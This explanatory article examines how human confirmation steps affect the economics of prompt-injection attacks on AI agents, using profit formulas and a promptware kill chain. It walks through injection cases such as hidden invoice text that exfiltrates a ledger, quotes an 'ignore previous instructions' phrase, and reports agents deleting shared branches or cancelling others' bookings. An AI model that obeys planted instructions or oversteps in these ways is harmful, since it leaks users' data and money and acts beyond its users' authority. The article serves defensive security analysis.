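# How removing human confirmation steps changes the economics of attacking AI agents

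## What is a confirmation step, and what does it protect against?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a web browser, a command line, an email account or a payment account. Besides drafting a letter to a supplier, as a chatbot can, an agent can send the letter and pay the supplier. A confirmation step is a point where an agent stops until a person approves its next action. It is usually a small box on the screen that describes the action and has two buttons.

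The confirmation step matters because agents act with their user's authority. A payment that an agent makes from a customer's account looks to the bank like any other payment from that account. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 widely used agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them paused at some point for a person's approval. But companies now also sell modes in which software approves the agent's actions or no approval is needed, and a thief who doesn't have to get past a person may find many more victims worth attacking.

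Each confirmation step makes an agent slightly less useful to the customer, who bought it to work without interruption. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five counterparts from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes agentic systems as "intended to operate without continuous human intervention".

The model at the centre of an agent can only produce text, so it cannot send an email itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives details such as the recipient, subject line and attachment. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that ordinary software then carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation, where the model processes it and makes its next request. The loop continues until the model stops making tool calls.

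In a confirmation step, the software holds an agent's request, shows it to someone, and runs it only if they approve. Some tools give developers no chance to add this step between the request and its execution. For instance, Anthropic runs its web search and web page tools on its own servers, and a developer's program usually gets no notice of a search until it is over.

### Why planted text can steer an agent

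A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever its tools return as a single stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may well comply. The cause, according to David C, is that a model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from other material.

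Computer security has sometimes fixed systems that let attackers pass off data as commands. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes telephone networks that carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person could whistle commands to the exchange. In the 1980s, a new standard stopped this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, and programmers have a technique that reliably keeps input from running as a command. David C thinks models may never get an equivalent. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone without authority can trick into using its own.

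Indirect prompt injection is the name for the trick when it comes through content that the agent reads. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file and waits for an agent to fetch it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing chat, among other systems. The attacker needs no access to the victim's computer or account, only a place to put some words, and there are a lot of such places. The security company Blue41 describes one in *Securing a European bank’s financial AI assistant*: the free-text description on a bank transfer, which the bank's assistant later reads out of the customer's transaction history. (In that case the planted text shaped the assistant's reply, turning it into a phishing message inside the bank's own app. A confirmation step on actions would not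 have helped, since the assistant took none.)

Early prompt injections were crude, such as a Wikipedia article edited to include a direct order to any AI system that read it. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), effective attacks now look more like a con artist's letter. OpenAI reprints an example that outside researchers reported in 2025, a friendly email about "restructuring materials". It includes, further down, a statement that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's email about a new employee process.

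### The invoice assistant

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm uses an agent with access to the firm's email, files and accounts. At the end of the month, the bookkeeper asks it to reconcile the supplier invoices against the ledger and list anything that doesn't match. One of the invoices the agent opens comes with a note. Below the ordinary lines about delivery dates, the note has a paragraph in white text on a white background. In it, an attacker claims that the supplier's auditors need to verify the account and that the customer's assistant has permission to help, and tells the assistant to email the full ledger to a given address before finishing. The auditors don't exist, and the address belongs to the attacker, who may be the supplier, someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox, or a stranger who sent a plausible invoice.

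If the injection works, the model's next tool call is a request to send an email with the ledger attached.

With a confirmation step, the software holds that request until the bookkeeper allows or denies it. The bookkeeper sees that the assistant is trying to email the ledger to an unfamiliar address. Reconciling invoices does not require emailing strangers, so there is a decent chance the bookkeeper will refuse, though approval fatigue, the drop in attention after many routine requests, will lower that chance. Without the step, the email is sent. The bookkeeper sees a correct list of mismatched invoices and has no reason to look further.

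Audit logs may not help reveal an attack afterwards either. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances and email. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can change contracts and approve payments. These actions look legitimate in the audit log because they are made under the agent's trusted identity, and this delays detection.

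*Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, by the security firm PromptArmor, demonstrates an attack very similar to the invoice attack on a real product, a spreadsheet agent made by the finance company Ramp. The user imports a table of industry growth figures from an outside source and asks the agent to compare them with their company's confidential financial model. White-on-white text in the table leads the agent to collect figures from the model and insert a formula that loads an image from the attacker's web address, with the figures added to the end of the address. When the spreadsheet requests the image, it sends the figures to the attacker. Ramp's agent inserted the formula without asking anyone for approval. Ramp fixed the flaw on March 16, 2026, 25 days after PromptArmor first reported it.

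PromptArmor had found nearly the same vulnerability in Claude for Excel, which did have a confirmation step. It asked the user to approve the edit but didn't show the formula, so a user could read the approval box carefully and still approve a formula that sent data out. Anthropic fixed this by adding a red warning that shows the whole formula whenever it could send traffic to an outside destination.

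Designers also have to choose where to put the question. OpenAI distinguishes between a source, which gives an attacker a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The invoice note is a source and the email tool is a sink. An agent has to read outside content to be useful, so OpenAI puts the question at the sink. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the software either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* includes a related rule that a website's instructions cannot authorise ChatGPT to share information. If a website's tool requests information from outside the current page, the user has to verify the request.

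The invoice attack is harder to stop if the attacker drops the white paragraph and just prints a false account number on the invoice. *ActGuard* (2026) presents a system that checks an agent's actions before they run. Under its instructions, the checking model should treat "Before answering, send money" to some account as an injection, because the user asked for no such transfer. It should accept a line giving the account to which a bill should be paid if the user has asked to pay the bill. That distinction is sensible, but the false account number would pass as harmless. A confirmation step would at least show the number to the bookkeeper, who would need to know the correct one to catch the fraud.

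### Kinds of confirmation step

Products ask for approval at quite different moments.

| Kind | What the person sees | How often it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a single action | The next command, message or click, often as one line of raw text | Before every action, or every action of a risky type |
| Approval of a plan | The sites or systems the agent will use and its general approach | Once at the start, and again if the agent needs to leave the plan |
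| Review of finished code | The old and new versions of each file, line by line | Once per batch of work, after the agent has written it |
| Authorisation of a payment | The payee and the amount | Once per payment |
| Live supervision | The agent's screen as it works | Never, or constantly: the person has to watch |

Approval of single actions is the most common kind of confirmation in the survey by Wang and colleagues, and it typically gives the person the least information. Some products' default prompt is little more than "Allow this action?" A coding agent that has to reorganise a program's login system can produce dozens of these prompts in a single task, so most such products offer a button that allows the same action from then on. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, for the company's browser agent, lists the choices in one version as allowing everything on the current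 website, allowing the action once, or denying it. Of the two ways to approve, only allowing the action once keeps the confirmation step in place for later actions. If the bookkeeper gave the assistant standing permission on the first of the month to send email, no prompt will appear when the assistant acts on the planted note and sends one on the thirtieth.

Approving a plan is easier for the user. In another version of the same browser agent, Claude lists the websites it wants to use and the approach it will follow, the user approves once, and Claude then works within those limits. But the agent writes the plan before it reads the note, so the bookkeeper would approve a harmless plan to open the invoices, compare them with the ledger and list the differences. Any protection comes later, when the agent has to ask again before it departs from the plan or does something sensitive, like downloading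 a file or typing private information into a page.

Review of finished code shows the person more than any other kind of confirmation, but it happens after the agent has already run its commands. The reviewer can reject a bad change to the program but can't take back a password that those commands leaked. Devin, a coding agent, combines this review with approval of a plan at the start.

Companies have tended to be stricter about payments. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it asked permission before sensitive actions such as a purchase. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue of agent products, also records that the user had to step in to check out a shopping cart. Anthropic goes further and bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases at all, whatever mode the user picks. The same list of prohibitions includes "Completing instructions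 from emails or web content", which roughly defines indirect prompt injection. If a model could follow that rule reliably, there would be little need for confirmation steps to guard against attackers.

Live supervision takes the most effort from people. ChatGPT agent had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise it on certain sites, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, which now says the product is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser asks by default before using a website, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* still advises people to review sensitive steps and to stop the task if the agent opens the wrong site. Supervision seems unlikely to last as a requirement, because a person who must watch the whole job could often have done it themselves.

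### Attacks, mistakes and overreach

A confirmation step can stop a harmful action whatever the cause, and attackers are only one cause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026 about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

1. Overeager behaviour. The agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find.
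2. An honest mistake. The agent misjudges how far an action reaches, and takes something shared for a test copy.
3. Prompt injection. Planted instructions turn the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
4. A misaligned model. The agent pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not see in practice.

Anthropic describes incidents from its own staff's use that involved no attacker. One user asked for a clean-up of old branches, meaning parallel versions of a program's code, and the agent started deleting the ones on the shared server. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have been a colleague's. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a similar case in Australia, where an assistant told to book gym classes reserved them beyond the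 permitted period and took another customer off a waiting list, which it could not undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by recommending that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

A mistake and an attack can look much alike to the person asked to confirm, since in both cases the agent proposes an odd action. But they affect the value of the confirmation step very differently. When a company removes the step, the model makes the same number of mistakes and more of them get through. Attackers can adapt by rewording their note until it works, presenting the request as part of the job, and targeting ten thousand firms instead of ten if the returns justify it. A person's record of catching mistakes is therefore weak evidence of how well they would catch an attack, such as an email to a plausible firm of auditors. The same caution applies to software that approves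 actions in a person's place. Anthropic says it tuned its own version to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes because those were what it had examples of.

The attackers considered here mostly want money. Prompt injection appeals to them because, as Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023, it takes less technical skill and costs less to run than earlier ways of subverting language models. Although a spy may accept a loss to get one particular record, a thief gives up on a method that fails too often to cover its costs. The effect of a confirmation step on a thief therefore depends on how much it reduces the profit from an attack.

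## How does a confirmation step change an attacker's profit?

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a simple formula for what an attack is worth to someone who only wants money. They adapted it from earlier work on the economics of ransomware:

value = profit per exploit × number of victims − cost of developing the attack

The formula explains why criminals have mostly attacked popular software. An attack on a program with 10,000 users probably costs less to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so the small program is often not worth attacking.

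An attack on agents needs a few more terms, because some injections fail, some approvers refuse, and reaching one more target may cost something:

- N is the number of agents the attacker targets.
- p is the chance that the injection works, meaning that the agent tries to do what the planted text asks.
- d is the catch rate, the share of harmful requests that the approver refuses. Without a confirmation step, d is zero.
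- V is what the attacker gains from each success.
- m is the cost of each additional target.
- F is the fixed cost of preparing the attack, which is the same for one target or a million.

The profit is then

profit = N(p(1 − d)V − m) − F

Out of N agents, pN make the harmful request. The approvers let a share 1 − d of those requests through, and each one earns the attacker V. The attacker spends m on every target, including the many where nothing happens, and F in any case. Setting the profit to zero and solving for N gives the break-even number of targets:

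N* = F / (p(1 − d)V − m)

V is what the attacker keeps, which can be far less than the victim loses or puts at risk. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, notes that banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. Thieves therefore need money mules, people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible route, and each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) gives an example with AI agents that trade on financial news. One false story can lead each agent to buy about $16,000 of an asset, while the attacker, who traded ahead of them, makes about $10 per agent.

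### How many targets an attack needs

Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker with the invoice note spends $2,000 preparing it, the note works on 1% of agents, each success brings in $50, and each extra target costs one cent. If no agent asks for confirmation, the average target brings in 50 cents. The attacker clears 49 cents per target and needs about 4,080 targets to recover the $2,000.

The table adds an approver, using two catch rates from the experiments described in the section on catch rates. The lower one, 13.6%, is how often paid testers refused a dangerous command in a study that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports. The higher one, 75.8%, represents a much more alert approver. The last row shows the catch rate at which this attacker stops making money on any target.

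| Catch rate (d) | Margin per target | Break-even number (N*) | Profit from 10,000 targets | Profit from 100,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no step) | $0.49 | about 4,080 | $2,900 | $47,000 |
| 13.6% | $0.42 | about 4,740 | $2,220 | $40,200 |
| 75.8% | $0.11 | about 18,000 | −$890 | $9,100 |
| 98% | $0.00 | none | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |

The weak confirmation step makes little difference to the attacker. It raises the break-even number by 16%, from 4,080 firms to 4,740, and someone who can send a note to 4,080 firms can nearly always send it to 4,740. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about attackers who use unreliable AI models. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model falsely reported a weakness, the attacker loses a tenth of the value and carries on.

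The 75.8% step more than quadruples the break-even number. Whether that stops the attack depends on how many agents the attacker can reach. The attacker loses money against a niche accounting product with 10,000 users but makes about $109,000 against a product with a million users.

Improving the catch rate also matters more when the rate is already high. Raising it from zero to 5% adds about 220 to the number of targets an attacker needs to break even. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds about 83,000, because it halves the attacker's remaining income.

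### When no number of targets is enough

An attack loses money at every scale if the average target brings in no more than it costs, that is, if p(1 − d)V ≤ m. Rearranged, the catch rate has to reach

d ≥ 1 − m/(pV)

In the example, the required catch rate is 98%, which would be hard for a bookkeeper to achieve. But that rate depends heavily on the attacker's cost per target. It falls to 80% if each target costs the attacker 10 cents instead of one, to 50% at 25 cents, and to 20% at 40 cents.

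At the other extreme, *Fake News, Real Crashes* puts the marginal cost of an extra victim at zero, since all the trading agents read the same feed. With m at zero, the attack becomes profitable with enough agents unless the catch rate is 100%. Herley objects to treating costs as zero because, if attacks were free, spam would overwhelm all other traffic and every profitable opportunity would disappear as soon as it came up. He's right that somebody pays for the infrastructure and for turning access into money. But even when m is above zero, the required catch rate is out of reach if m is small compared with pV.

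Confirmation steps work better alongside other defences. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) includes in the attacker's expected gain the chance that a service provider, such as a bank, rescues the victim after the attack succeeds. Suppose the bank in the example reverses half of the fraudulent payments, so that V is effectively $25. The attacker then needs about 8,300 targets to break even with no confirmation step and about 39,600 with the 75.8% step. The step now adds roughly 31,000 targets to the break-even number, compared with 14,000 without the reversals.

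The second defence can also be a confirmation step outside the agent. In an experiment by Carlini and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet operated an e-banking website through browser commands and filled in a $500 international payment. The bank requires two-factor confirmation before it wires money to a new recipient, so that step would have blocked a real attacker whether or not the agent asked anyone to confirm.

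### Smaller thefts and alarms

An approver filters out some attempts and also limits how much the attacker can ask for. The bookkeeper might approve a $50 processing fee without much thought but stop a $5,000 payment to a new account. Because d rises with V, an attacker facing an approver will choose the amount that maximizes (1 − d)V.

A confirmation step limits an attacker to small requests only if people refuse large ones much more often. A $50 request that people refuse 13.6% of the time is worth $43.20 on average once it reaches them. A $500 request is worth more than that unless people refuse it over 91% of the time. If people are that wary of large sums, removing the step helps the attacker far more than the 13.6% refusal rate suggests, because the attacker can move from $50 to $500 and the break-even number falls from 4,740 to about 400.

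This kind of limit depends on what the approver can see. The approval box in Claude for Excel that hid the formula did not limit what the formula could send.

Third, a person who spots the attack can warn others, so a thief who fails to fool one person may lose access to everyone else. Carlini and colleagues describe this risk for malware that emails itself to a victim's contacts, where one contact who isn't fooled can warn the victim and end the whole operation.

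Even very inattentive users, who catch only 13.6% of requests, will almost certainly notice this attack before the attacker breaks even. On average, someone catches it after about seven requests (1/0.136 is 7.4). The attacker needs to reach 4,740 targets to break even, and by then the agents have made about 47 requests. The chance that nobody has refused any of them is about one in a thousand.

Noticing is only useful if the person reports it and someone acts. A bookkeeper who clicks "deny", mutters something about the software and goes back to the ledger has protected one firm. Let r be the share of refusals that lead somebody to shut the attack down at once. The attack then reaches 1/(pdr) targets on average before it ends, and the expected profit is

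(p(1 − d)V − m)/(pdr) − F

If every refusal led to a shutdown, the attacker would make about $310 before the shutdown, which doesn't cover the fixed cost of $2,000. The attack is profitable only if fewer than about one refusal in six leads to a shutdown. With the 75.8% approver, one in 137 is enough to make the attack a loss. In this example, a weak confirmation step protects users better than a strong one if all of its refusals reach a security team that can act immediately and the strong step's refusals reach no one.

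This calculation favors the defender by assuming that targets receive the attack one after another and that the shutdown is instant. Ramp's fix took 25 days, and an attacker who sends every invoice on the same night has finished before the first report comes in. Attackers can't always be that quick, because they have to wait for agents to read the planted text. A poisoned web page may need weeks to get enough visits, and anyone can find it during that time. Herley notes that mass attacks are hard to hide and alert rival criminals as well as defenders.

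### Asking again

An agent can repeat a request that was refused, and the attacker can include an instruction to do so in the planted note. If the approver refuses each request independently with probability d, the chance that at least one of k requests gets through is 1 − d^k.

| Catch rate per request | 1 request | 3 requests | 10 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 86% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
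| 75.8% | 24% | 56% | 94% |
| 98% | 2% | 6% | 18% |

An approver who usually rejects a single malicious request gives little protection when the attacker can keep asking. With ten requests per agent, a confirmation step that blocks each one 75.8% of the time raises the attacker's break-even number only to about 4,360, from 4,080 with no step.

Real requests aren't independent, and assuming they are could cause an error in either direction. Someone who has just refused to email the ledger to a stranger may be suspicious of a second attempt, or may assume the software is malfunctioning and click "allow" to get on with the job. People also refuse less often as they tire. In the study Anthropic reported, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

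*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated an agent's requests to an assumed human reviewer. It found that persistent requests eventually got through, but that automatically denying everything after a fixed number of requests restored a limit on the harm. With a cap of three requests, an attacker facing the approver who blocks 75.8% of malicious requests succeeds at most 56% of the time.

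The effect of a cap also depends on what happens when the agent reaches it. Claude Code's automated approver stops after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the program goes back to asking the user. That limits attempts against the software but gives the attacker a new chance to fool a person. Ending the task would be safer, but some legitimate jobs would go unfinished. A cap that resets with each session also gives the attacker more attempts if the note is still in the mailbox when the bookkeeper asks for another reconciliation at the end of next month.

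### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

Attacks fall into two types, depending on the cost per target, m. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) calls an attack scalable if its cost grows more slowly than the number of people attacked. Non-scalable, or targeted, attacks take some effort for each person.

His example of a scalable attack is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. Suppose it also cost $2,800, so the spammer broke even. A targeted attacker who spends one hour of minimum-wage work on each victim can reach 386 people for the same money. In an experiment Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, which is 4.5 times as many. But the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many people, so the targeted attacker can't make up the difference by being more convincing.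 Personalising the emails would be worthwhile for the spammer only if it added less than about three thousandths of a cent to the cost of each.

A targeted attacker has to find richer victims instead, and must be able to identify them. Most people aren't rich enough to be worth targeting. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), a report on Herley's conference talk, quotes his conclusion that "most users never see most attacks."

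The invoice attack described so far is scalable, since doubling the number of targets from 4,080 to 8,160 raises its total cost by only 2%. If the attacker instead had to spend an hour on each firm, at $7.25 an hour, and the injection worked 1% of the time, each success would have to bring in $725 to cover the labor without a confirmation step. A confirmation step with a 13.6% catch rate would raise that to about $840, and one with a 75.8% catch rate would raise it to about $3,000.

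A confirmation step doesn't automatically make a scalable attack non-scalable. Herley counts an attack as non-scalable if any part of it takes effort for each target or resists full automation, which includes scams that start with a mass email and then turn into a long correspondence with whoever replies. Phishing is a standard example of a scalable attack, even though it has always needed a person to click on something, because the click costs the attacker nothing. The attacker's costs rise when the victim would refuse a generic request and has to be convinced. For example, a bookkeeper who won't send the ledger to unnamed "auditors" might send it to an address one letter off from that of the firm's real auditors, but the attacker first has to find out who those auditors are.

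If the firm removes the step, the attacker no longer needs the auditors' name, provided the generic paragraph still fools the agent. The attacker can put the same paragraph on 10,000 invoices, and the cost per target falls from several dollars to a cent. This is probably the largest change that removing a human step can make to the economics. It only happens where people were alert enough to force attackers to do research, because the generic paragraph already worked on people who approve nearly everything.

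AI is lowering the cost of that research. Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers have so far had to choose between breadth and depth, and that language models could give them both. They had models search half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron for passwords and other secrets. The cheapest model services cost $60 to $100 for the whole collection, or about 40 to 67 cents per employee, whereas a conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 in total. At 40 cents per target, the illustrative invoice attack would lose money against any approver who caught more than 20% of requests. But those prices are from early 2025, and prices had already been falling steeply. GPT-4o mini was more precise than the original GPT-4 had been at launch, for a hundredth of the price. As tailoring gets cheaper, an alert approver becomes less of an obstacle, even if no company removes the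 confirmation step.

### Careful users protect careless ones

Users of the same product will have different settings, and an attacker often can't tell who has which. Florêncio and Herley studied a similar situation with passwords, asking why most internet users escape harm even though so many choose bad passwords and ignore warnings. They argue that a mass attacker gets the average result over everyone attacked, so an attack can be unprofitable even when many individual users would be easy victims.

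Some people use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. The attacker gets into one account in a million but pays for every attempt. Customers with this habit escape because too few people share it to make the attack profitable.

The same reasoning applies to confirmation steps. In the invoice attack, if every user has the 75.8% step, the average target brings in about 12 cents. If each target costs the attacker 20 cents, the attack isn't worth launching. When some users switch the step off, nothing happens to them at first, because the attacker would still lose money on average. Once about 21% have switched it off, the attack becomes profitable, given enough targets. It then also reaches the users who kept the step, and they have to deal with requests that nobody would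 otherwise have sent them.

Each user who turns off the confirmation step gets the full benefit of fewer interruptions but bears only part of the added risk. Individual experience is therefore a poor guide to the step's value, since thousands of people can run agents without it for months, see no attacks, and reasonably conclude that it was useless.

Targeted attackers also gain when more people drop the step, because targets worth attacking become easier to find. Herley shows how hard the search is when such targets are rare. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit, they have to find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among good targets than among the rest. If one target in 100 is worth attacking, the feature only has to be five times more common. A job advertisement for a bookkeeper who can "manage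 autonomous agents" might be such a feature.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Some attackers don't care about profit. Carlini and colleagues mention curiosity, ideology, disruption and espionage as other motives for attacking computers, and Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who are after one particular person or who value the prize at more than its monetary worth. The break-even number is irrelevant to a spy who wants one company's ledger. The spy cares about the chances of succeeding against that company and of being noticed.

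Suppose the spy plants 100 separate notes where the company's agent will read them, each with a 1% chance of working. With no confirmation step, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. An approver who refuses 13.6% of malicious requests reduces it only to 58%, while one who refuses 75.8% reduces it to about 21%. The more alert approver also has a 53% chance of refusing at least one request and perhaps starting to ask where it came from. That risk may matter more than the lower success rate to a spy who hopes to stay inside the company for years, but it may not matter at all to a saboteur who wants to delete the ledger.

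Profit-seeking attackers compare targets, so they have reason to pass up a profitable attack when a better one is available. Florêncio and Herley cite an attack that researchers found on European payment cards, which made a shop's terminal accept a wrong PIN. Criminals had little reason to use it, because shops in Europe also accepted American cards that needed no PIN. Similarly, a confirmation step on one company's agent may just send thieves to a competitor's, and the first company to drop the step may attract attacks that its own break-even number wouldn't predict. Competition among thieves partly offsets this, because those who empty the same accounts have to share the money, and V falls as more of them arrive. The offset is smaller for stolen data, since several thieves can copy the same ledger.

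The formula's most questionable assumption is that p and d are independent. It multiplies the chance of fooling the model by the chance of getting past the approver, but a story about auditors that convinces the agent may also convince the bookkeeper. If the injections that work best on models also produce the most believable requests, approvers will catch a smaller share of successful injections than a test with randomly chosen harmful requests would suggest.

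Better models could widen this gap. *SecPO* (2026) describes a training method that makes a model harder to hijack. The method raised the average cost of finding a successful injection from $5.92 to $34.90. The attacks that still worked often presented the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one set of 140 successful attacks, the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of them. This training lowers p and raises F, which both reduce the attacker's profit. It also removes the crude attacks that a person would have caught most easily, leaving the approver with the plausible ones.

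Two approvers can also miss the same commands. In the experiment Anthropic reported, an automated approver missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers refused 13.6% of all the commands but only 6 of those 116, or about 5%. A company that has a person review what an automated approver allows will therefore overestimate its protection if it multiplies their separate miss rates.

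## At which stages of an attack is a person asked?

After a planted note reaches an agent, the agent must still follow the note, find the ledger and send it somewhere, and a defender who prevents any one of these steps stops the theft. Security engineers call such a sequence a kill chain. The term comes from American military doctrine, which divides an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and treats them as a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process.

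*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) applied the idea to computer intrusions at the arms company Lockheed Martin. In its model, an intruder researches a target, builds a malicious file, delivers it, gets its code to run, installs a back door, opens a channel for remote control and only then steals anything. In the paper's example, an attacker tries three times in seven months, at first with an exploit that has no patch, and fails each time because the defenders can block another phase. Attackers reuse tools to save money, so a defender who recognises the reused parts forces them to pay for new ones.

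The paper's table of defences includes people in one cell, as a "vigilant user" who might notice something odd at the delivery stage. That made sense when a person had to open the attachment. An agent opens the invoices itself, so a person is now involved only near the end of the attack chain, if at all.

### Seven stages of an attack on an agent

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) adapts the kill chain to AI. It uses "promptware" to mean text, images or audio that make a model carry out an attack, as malware does with a computer. The chain had five stages in the paper's first version, and the second version added reconnaissance and command-and-control.

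| Stage | What happens | Does an agent usually ask a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The planted text enters the material that the model reads | Rarely, though some browser agents ask before using a website |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to ignore its safety training or its developer's rules | No, because there is no tool call to hold |
| Reconnaissance | The agent finds out which files, tools and accounts it can reach | Rarely, once the user has connected them |
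| Persistence | The text stays where the agent will read it again | Often for installing software, but not for an email already in the mailbox |
| Command and control | The agent fetches new orders from the attacker over the internet | Rarely, since this is also reading |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other programs, devices or people | Often for sending a message, rarely for automatic copying between systems |
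| Action on objective | The agent sends data out, pays, deletes or runs the attacker's code | Often |

Asking a person to confirm at initial access would do little good. The bookkeeper would see something like "Open this supplier's invoice?" and agree, because opening invoices is the job and the white text is invisible. Brodt and colleagues point out that without this confirmation, one poisoned document can compromise every user whose agent retrieves it.

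Privilege escalation, also known as jailbreaking, here means getting the model to do things it has been trained or told to refuse, rather than gaining extra rights on a user account. A person watching would see no confirmation request at this stage, and an attacker who succeeds can get the agent to use tools in ways its developer ruled out. Many attacks can skip this stage because the planted instructions may only require something the model would do anyway, such as emailing an attachment, which an invoice assistant probably does routinely.

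In a promptware attack, the agent does the reconnaissance from inside, after the break-in, whereas the intruder in Lockheed Martin's kill chain does it beforehand. If the agent had to ask the bookkeeper to approve its file search, the bookkeeper would see something much like the searches needed to reconcile invoices. If the agent can search without asking, the attacker's note doesn't have to name the ledger or its folder, so the same note works on thousands of firms. Brodt and colleagues reviewed defences for every stage and found none for reconnaissance.

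An attack can persist in two ways, and a confirmation step helps with only one. Some agents keep a long-term memory, which they load into every new conversation. If planted text led the invoice assistant to save "always copy statements to this address", a confirmation box showing that sentence would give the bookkeeper a fair chance of noticing, and Brodt and colleagues recommend asking for confirmation before such a save. Planted text can also stay in a mailbox or calendar until the agent next retrieves it. The agent doesn't save anything in this case, so the bookkeeper has nothing to approve. Either way, the attacker gets further attempts without sending anything more.

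Command and control lets an attacker change the plan after the injection, for example by stealing the ledger this week and redirecting a payment next week. A person asked to confirm this step would see a request to load a web page. Only two incidents in Brodt and colleagues' catalogue did this through prompts alone. *Reprompt* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes one of them, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. The user had to click only once, on a genuine Microsoft link, and Copilot then kept fetching instructions from the attacker's server. In several other incidents, the agent ran a command that installed conventional malware. Many coding agents do ask before running commands.

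Lateral movement can succeed even when a person is looking at the message that spreads the attack. In one experiment in the catalogue, planted text made an email assistant copy that text and private data into new drafts, which the users then sent themselves. Attacks can also spread through support tickets that software automatically copies from a customer-facing system into a developer's task list. In both cases, the attacker reaches new victims without extra effort.

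A person sees the most detail at the last stage, where the request names a recipient, a sum or a file, but an agent doesn't always ask even then. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that its permissions covered. Its agent mode, which worked through a remote browser, gave users no way to approve or deny actions and opened Gmail without asking.

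Michael and Roesner saw Claude create an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". A draft does little harm until somebody sends it, but a user who wanted to be asked first had no better option, because the only stricter setting blocked the tool altogether.

### How many stages do attacks complete?

Brodt and colleagues sorted 36 prominent studies and real incidents by the number of stages each one completed.

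| Period | Incidents | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Share with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 58% |
| 2025–2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 71% |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 61% |

No attack completed more than five. The total with four or more is 22, which fits the "at least twenty-one" in the paper's abstract.

The rise within the catalogue is real, but it is better evidence of what is possible than of what thieves do. Many entries are demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to show a long chain, while a thief has reason to prefer a short one because every extra stage can fail. Stealing a ledger through an invoice needs three or four stages at most, and adding a worm or a remote-control channel would not make the ledger more valuable.

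The catalogue is more useful for deciding where to ask. Persistence appears in 18 of the 36 incidents, lateral movement in 11 and command and control through prompts in two. A confirmation step on writing to memory could have affected half of these attacks at best, and probably fewer, because some of those 18 persisted in mailboxes. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) also describes the stages as optional and not necessarily in order. Blocking a stage stops only the attacks that need it. Every attack needs a way in and some harmful result, and asking about the way in is hopeless, so designers can only ask about the result.

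### EchoLeak: an attack with nothing to approve

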